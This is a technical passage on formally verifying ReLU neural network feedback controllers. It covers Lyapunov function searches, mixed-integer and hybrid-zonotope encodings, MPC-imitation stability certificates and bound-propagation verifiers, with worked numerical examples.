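The closed loop may still be stable when the search for a Lyapunov function fails. Blondel and colleagues proved in 2001 that no algorithm can decide stability for all piecewise-affine maps with two or more state variables, so every search must fail or run forever on some systems. Samanipour and Poonawala give the harmonic oscillator, a mass on a spring without friction, as a case where their algorithm adds neurons indefinitely. The oscillator is stable but never converges, so no function can strictly decrease along its trajectories.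 Even if $V$ were only required not to increase, it would have to be constant along each closed orbit, which is impossible for a piecewise-affine function because the orbits are curved.

The domain may also be too large. On $[-6, 6]$, the running example has no Lyapunov function, because a state that starts at the fixed point 5 stays there. One can detect such cases by solving for the fixed points of all regions before the search, and then choose a smaller domain or start from an invariant set.

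If the domain is suitable, the usual next step is to split the regions where the conditions fail. This helps when $V$ has too few pieces, as with the square level sets above. It does not guarantee progress, because a new neuron in a one-layer network adds a hyperplane across the whole domain and can change $V$ far from the region it was meant to split. The larger network can still represent the old function by giving the new neuron an output weight of zero, but the next function may still violate the conditions.

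Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis*, enrich the function directly instead of adding neurons. They write it as a difference of two maxima,

$$V(x) = \max(0, \alpha_1^\top x, \alpha_2^\top x, \dots) - \max(\beta_1^\top x, \beta_2^\top x, \dots),$$

and choose each $\beta_j$ as a combination of the $\alpha_i$ whose weights add up to less than 1, so that $V$ is positive away from the origin by construction. With one state, $\alpha = \pm 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ give $V = |x| - 0.5x$, which falls at different rates on the two sides of zero. The search then only has to achieve the decrease, and it can add terms to either maximum if the current ones are not enough. Changing from affine to quadratic pieces is another way to enrich $V$, and for slowly decaying rotations it can replace many flat pieces with one.

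One should also look for a trajectory that diverges, starting simulations at the states where the conditions failed. If a simulation appears to grow, its sequence of regions can provide a proof. For regions that meet at the origin, multiply their matrices $M_k$ in the order of the visits and look for a real eigenvalue greater than 1. In the one-neuron example, the state visits the region $x_1 \ge 0$ once and the region $x_1 \le 0$ twice. The product of the three matrices is

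$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.566 & -0.81 \\ 0.378 & 0.27 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its larger eigenvalue is 1.255, with the eigenvector $(1, 0.384)$. The trajectory from that vector must then actually visit the regions in the assumed order, as it does here. If it does not, the eigenvalue only rules out a single quadratic function that ignores the regions, and the closed loop may still be stable.

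## Verifying the network without converting it

A solver can sometimes prove a property of a controller without listing its regions. It keeps the network's weights as constraints and decides whether a neuron is on or off only where the answer depends on it. This can be as exact as conversion, and it can work for networks with far too many regions to list. In the worst case, the solver avoids storing the regions but still has to try exponentially many activation patterns.

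### One binary variable per neuron

A mixed-integer program describes each hidden neuron with a few linear inequalities and a variable $\beta$ that must be 0 or 1. The inequalities need a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's pre-activation, so the domain has to be bounded. On $[-2, 2]$, the first neuron of network A has a pre-activation $p = -0.7x + 1$ between $-0.4$ and $2.4$. In the form that Schwan, Jones and Kuhn use in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, the constraints on its output $z$ are

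$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge p, \qquad z \le p + 0.4\,(1 - \beta), \qquad z \le 2.4\,\beta.$$

If $\beta = 1$, the second and third inequalities force $z = p$, and the first then requires $p \ge 0$. If $\beta = 0$, the first and last force $z = 0$, and the second requires $p \le 0$. The second neuron has the same four inequalities, with bounds $-2.4$ and $0.4$.

Suppose we want to know how far the output of network A can exceed the linear law $u = -0.5x$ on this domain. The solver maximises $u + 0.5x$. It first lets each $\beta$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary LP with optimum 0.343. This is only an upper bound, because the relaxed constraints allow the first neuron any output up to $\tfrac67(p + 0.4)$. The solver then *branches* on that neuron. With $\beta = 1$ the optimum is $2/7 \approx 0.286$, and with $\beta = 0$ it is 0. Both values are exact, so the answer is $2/7$,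 at $x = -10/7$. The solver doesn't need to branch on the second neuron, because that neuron's output enters $u$ with a minus sign and maximising already pushes it down to the correct value. If we had only asked whether the excess stays below 0.35, the first LP would have been enough.

One LP can therefore rule out many regions at once, but it is not guaranteed to. Verifying input-output properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) note in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*.

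Tight bounds on the pre-activations speed up the search and limit the error caused by the solver's tolerance. If a solver accepts $\beta = 10^{-5}$ as zero, the constraint $z \le 2.4\beta$ lets a neuron that should be off output at most 0.000024, whereas bounds of $\pm 10^6$ would let it output 10.

### Stability certificates for networks that imitate MPC

Schwan and colleagues compare a network with the MPC controller it imitates, without computing the explicit MPC law. They put the optimality conditions of the MPC problem into the same program, using one binary variable per inequality to enforce that the inequality is active or its multiplier is zero.

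Their simplest test needs an MPC law that tolerates input disturbances up to some size. If the largest difference between the network and this law is no greater, the network satisfies the constraints and brings the state into a small set around the equilibrium. The other two tests use the optimal MPC cost $J^*(x)$ as a Lyapunov function. The direct one requires

$$J^*(x^+) - J^*(x) \le -\varepsilon \lVert x \rVert^2$$

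for every tested state, with a small $\varepsilon > 0$. The indirect one looks for a feasible plan that begins with the network's input and costs more than $J^*(x)$ by at most the cost of the first step minus $\varepsilon \lVert x \rVert^2$. The remainder of that plan, extended by one step, is then a feasible plan from the next state, which proves that $J^*$ falls. The extension relies on the usual terminal conditions of MPC, which the direct test does not need.

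In the running example, $J^*(x) = 4.2x^2$ near the origin. The slightly mistrained law $u = -0.69x$ gives $x^+ = 0.51x$, which lowers the cost to about $1.09x^2$, so the law easily passes the direct test.

Schwan and colleagues applied the tests to a DC-DC power converter with two states (current and voltage) and one input between 0 and 1. One controller, a small piecewise-affine network with an optimisation layer, differed from its MPC law by up to 0.24, but both Lyapunov tests proved stability. The other, a ReLU network with two layers of 50 neurons, imitated a law that tolerates disturbances of 0.1. The network's largest error was 0.073, which is within that tolerance, so it passed the simplest test.

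For the direct test, Schwan and colleagues compute a polyhedron that contains the stable region, so a state inside the polyhedron is not guaranteed to be in that region. Their theorem also treats the set of tested states as invariant, but the program checks only that the next state is feasible for the MPC problem, not that the state after it is. A sublevel set of $J^*$ that lies entirely inside the tested set avoids this gap.

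In networks with one to six hidden layers of 10 to 100 neurons, the time to run the simplest test grew exponentially with both depth and width, on a scale from one second to 10,000 seconds on a 32-thread workstation. The number of binary variables depends on the neurons and the MPC constraints, not on the number of states. But larger plants are still likely to take longer, because they usually have more constraints and need larger networks.

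The certificate of Fabiani and Goulart limits both the network's largest error and the error's Lipschitz constant, its greatest rate of change. The Lipschitz condition can fail even when the error is tiny. For the law with slope $-0.69$, the error is tiny, but its Lipschitz constant on $[-2, 2]$ is 0.69 because only the network's output still changes between the states where the MPC law and the network saturate. The constant is 0.01 near the origin, the only place where the condition has to hold.

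To find the MPC law's slope without listing its regions, Fabiani and Goulart shift the state by one unit along each axis while keeping the active constraints fixed. The resulting changes in the control input are the columns of the gain matrix. They tested the method on chains of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, using a laptop:

| States | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Largest error (s) | Lipschitz constant (s) | Explicit MPC law |
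|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 2,235 regions, 122 s |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 224.6 | 0.8 | 9,161 regions, 810 s |
| 8 | 2 | 60 | 1,083 | 36.3 | stopped after an hour |
| 8 | 3 | 60 | 2,126 | 1,371 | stopped after an hour |

The network in the last row and one of two further networks failed the Lipschitz condition, but both performed almost as well as MPC in simulation. For a fixed number of inputs, the computing time depended only weakly on the number of states.

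Schwan and colleagues tried this certificate on a two-state plant with networks of up to four layers of 30 neurons. None of the networks met the conditions for convergence to the equilibrium, but even some very small ones passed the direct test. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) extends the error condition to linear plants whose matrices vary within known limits. Solving a single mixed-integer program then proves that the state ends up in a set of adjustable size.

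### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope describes a set through continuous variables between $-1$ and $1$, binary variables that equal $-1$ or $1$, and linear equations that link them. The graph of a ReLU, the set of all pairs $(p, \max(0, p))$, consists of two line segments on a bounded domain. One binary variable selects the segment, and the continuous variables give the position on it. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) combines these graphs into an exact description of the whole network. Each neuron adds four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations. Network A on an interval therefore needs nine continuous variables, two binary variables and six equations.

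A state $x$ enters the target set in one step if $(x, u)$ lies on the network's graph and $Ax + Bu$ lies in the target. Adding the second condition as further equations gives the exact preimage, which is also a hybrid zonotope. Zhang and colleagues computed five backward steps for a double integrator with two states and for a ground robot with four. Both controllers had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. For the double integrator, clipping the input added two neurons, for a total of 17, so five steps needed $5 \cdot 17 = 85$ binary variables.

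Building the sets took 0.05 seconds for the double integrator and 0.01 seconds for the robot, because it only involves stacking matrices. The safety checks took longer, at 0.64 and 0.75 seconds, because they use mixed-integer programs to search the sets for an initial state. On the double integrator, two approximate methods took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds and raised a false alarm. They ran in a different programming language, so their times are a less reliable basis for comparison than the false alarm.

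A description with 85 binary variables is compact, but it does not show the shape of the set. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* limits the number of binary variables. It ranks the undecided neurons by the area of the triangle that encloses the ReLU's graph, which is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 2.4 = 0.48$ for the first neuron of network A on $[-2, 2]$. The neurons with the largest triangles keep their binary variables, and for the rest, the triangle approximates the graph. The sets are exact if the number of binary variables is not limited.

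### Bound propagation with branching

*Bound propagation* replaces each undecided neuron with two straight lines, one above the ReLU's graph and one below it, and carries the resulting linear bounds through the network. The lower line is $\alpha p$, where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. For the earlier question about network A, this gives

$$u + 0.5x \le 0.2 + \alpha + (0.7\alpha - 0.1)\,x.$$

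With $\alpha = 0$, the bound on $[-2, 2]$ is 0.4. With $\alpha = 1/7$, the state cancels and the bound is 0.343, as good as the LP's. If we fix the first neuron as on, $\alpha = 2/7$ gives the exact maximum of $2/7$.

The calculation needs no LP solver and uses only operations that run efficiently on graphics processors. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that processes tens of thousands of subproblems at once. When a bound is inconclusive, such a verifier either divides the input box or splits an undecided neuron into its two cases. For a ReLU controller with a linear plant, the method becomes exact once it has split all undecided neurons, if it enforces the inequality that defines each case. Simple bound propagation does not enforce these inequalities, so the verifier adds multipliers for them.

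Li and colleagues treat the plant, the controller and the Lyapunov function as a single function, so one can change the property without changing the method. Their two-state example checks $V(x^+) < 0.9\,V(x) + 10^{-6}$ on a box. The small constant avoids trouble at the equilibrium, but because of it the condition proves only that $V$ falls to about $10^{-5}$, not to zero, for trajectories that stay in the box.

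For nonlinear plants, splitting neurons is not enough, because the bounds on the dynamics also introduce errors. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) enclose the dynamics between piecewise-affine bounds and either refine these bounds or split a neuron. They link all time steps in one calculation, which preserves the dependence of later states on earlier ones. They replace mixed-integer programs because, they say, these do not scale to large networks.

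Two other recent papers make a similar choice. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) states that exact verification is difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes a move from mixed-integer programs to bound propagation with branching.

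These methods can still handle only a modest number of states. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which trains certificates for randomly disturbed systems, reports a limit of five states. Fabiani and Goulart reached eight states with about 60 neurons, and Schwan and colleagues reached 600 neurons with two states. Hyperlyve, which does extract regions, handled a ten-state system, but the regions were those of the Lyapunov function. These figures don't establish the limit for a large network with many states.

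### When conversion repays its cost

For a single property, searching the network directly is usually better, since the solver can stop as soon as it finds a proof or a counterexample. For one of Fabiani and Goulart's eight-state networks, with 60 neurons and two control inputs, the certificate took 19 minutes on a laptop. By the one-layer rule of thumb, a network of that size has about three billion regions, which would take roughly four terabytes to store.

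A finished list of regions can save time when there are many properties to check. If conversion takes $c$ seconds, a check on the list $l$ seconds and a direct search $s$ seconds, conversion saves time for more than $c/(s - l)$ properties, provided that $l < s$. A list of 2,000 regions takes about two seconds to check at one millisecond per LP, so if each direct search takes ten seconds, the list soon saves more time than the conversion took. A network with 40 neurons and four inputs has up to about 100,000 regions, and checking them one after another would take 100 seconds. If direct searches take 13 seconds, as the first one in the table did, such a list never saves time. Retraining the hidden layers makes the list obsolete.

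There appears to be no like-for-like benchmark that shows when to convert a network and when to verify it directly. Fabiani and Goulart compare certifying a network with computing the explicit MPC law, not with converting the network. Chang and colleagues measured their speed-ups for trees using a general-purpose solver rather than a specialised network verifier. A fair test would run a region-based tool and a verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN on the same controllers, properties and hardware, and would include the conversion time.

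Neither method gives a full region of attraction with little computation. A direct search can confirm a given Lyapunov function on a box, which certifies the sublevel sets inside the box but may miss much of the region. Successive preimages approach the full region, but their descriptions grow with each step. In the running example, the 33rd preimage is a single interval, but representing it as a hybrid zonotope would take 66 binary variables.

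A human-readable control law requires conversion, and the result is readable only if the controller has few regions. A lookup table on the device also requires conversion, but its memory use is often a reason to avoid it. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu originally used tables of more than 2 gigabytes. According to Clavière and colleagues, its designers proposed 45 neural networks totaling about 3 megabytes because the tables were too large for older aircraft computers. If a table runs on the device, a mixed-integer program can compute its largest deviation from the network. The encoding of Schwan and colleagues also accepts piecewise-affine maps, with one binary variable per region, so it can check a merged or rounded list of regions against the original network.

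The two approaches also work well together near the equilibrium, where solvers often have difficulty. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves local stability separately in a small ball and uses a solver that combines logic with interval arithmetic everywhere else, but reports that the solver can still fail near the ball's surface. For a ReLU controller, one can convert only the few regions around the equilibrium and make the ball as large as those regions allow. In network A, the exact law $u = -0.7x$ covers all states with $|x| \le 1$. For $1 \le |x| \le 4$, a direct search only has to prove that $|x|$ falls at every step. Small tolerances do not matter there because $|x|$ falls by at least 0.2 per step.
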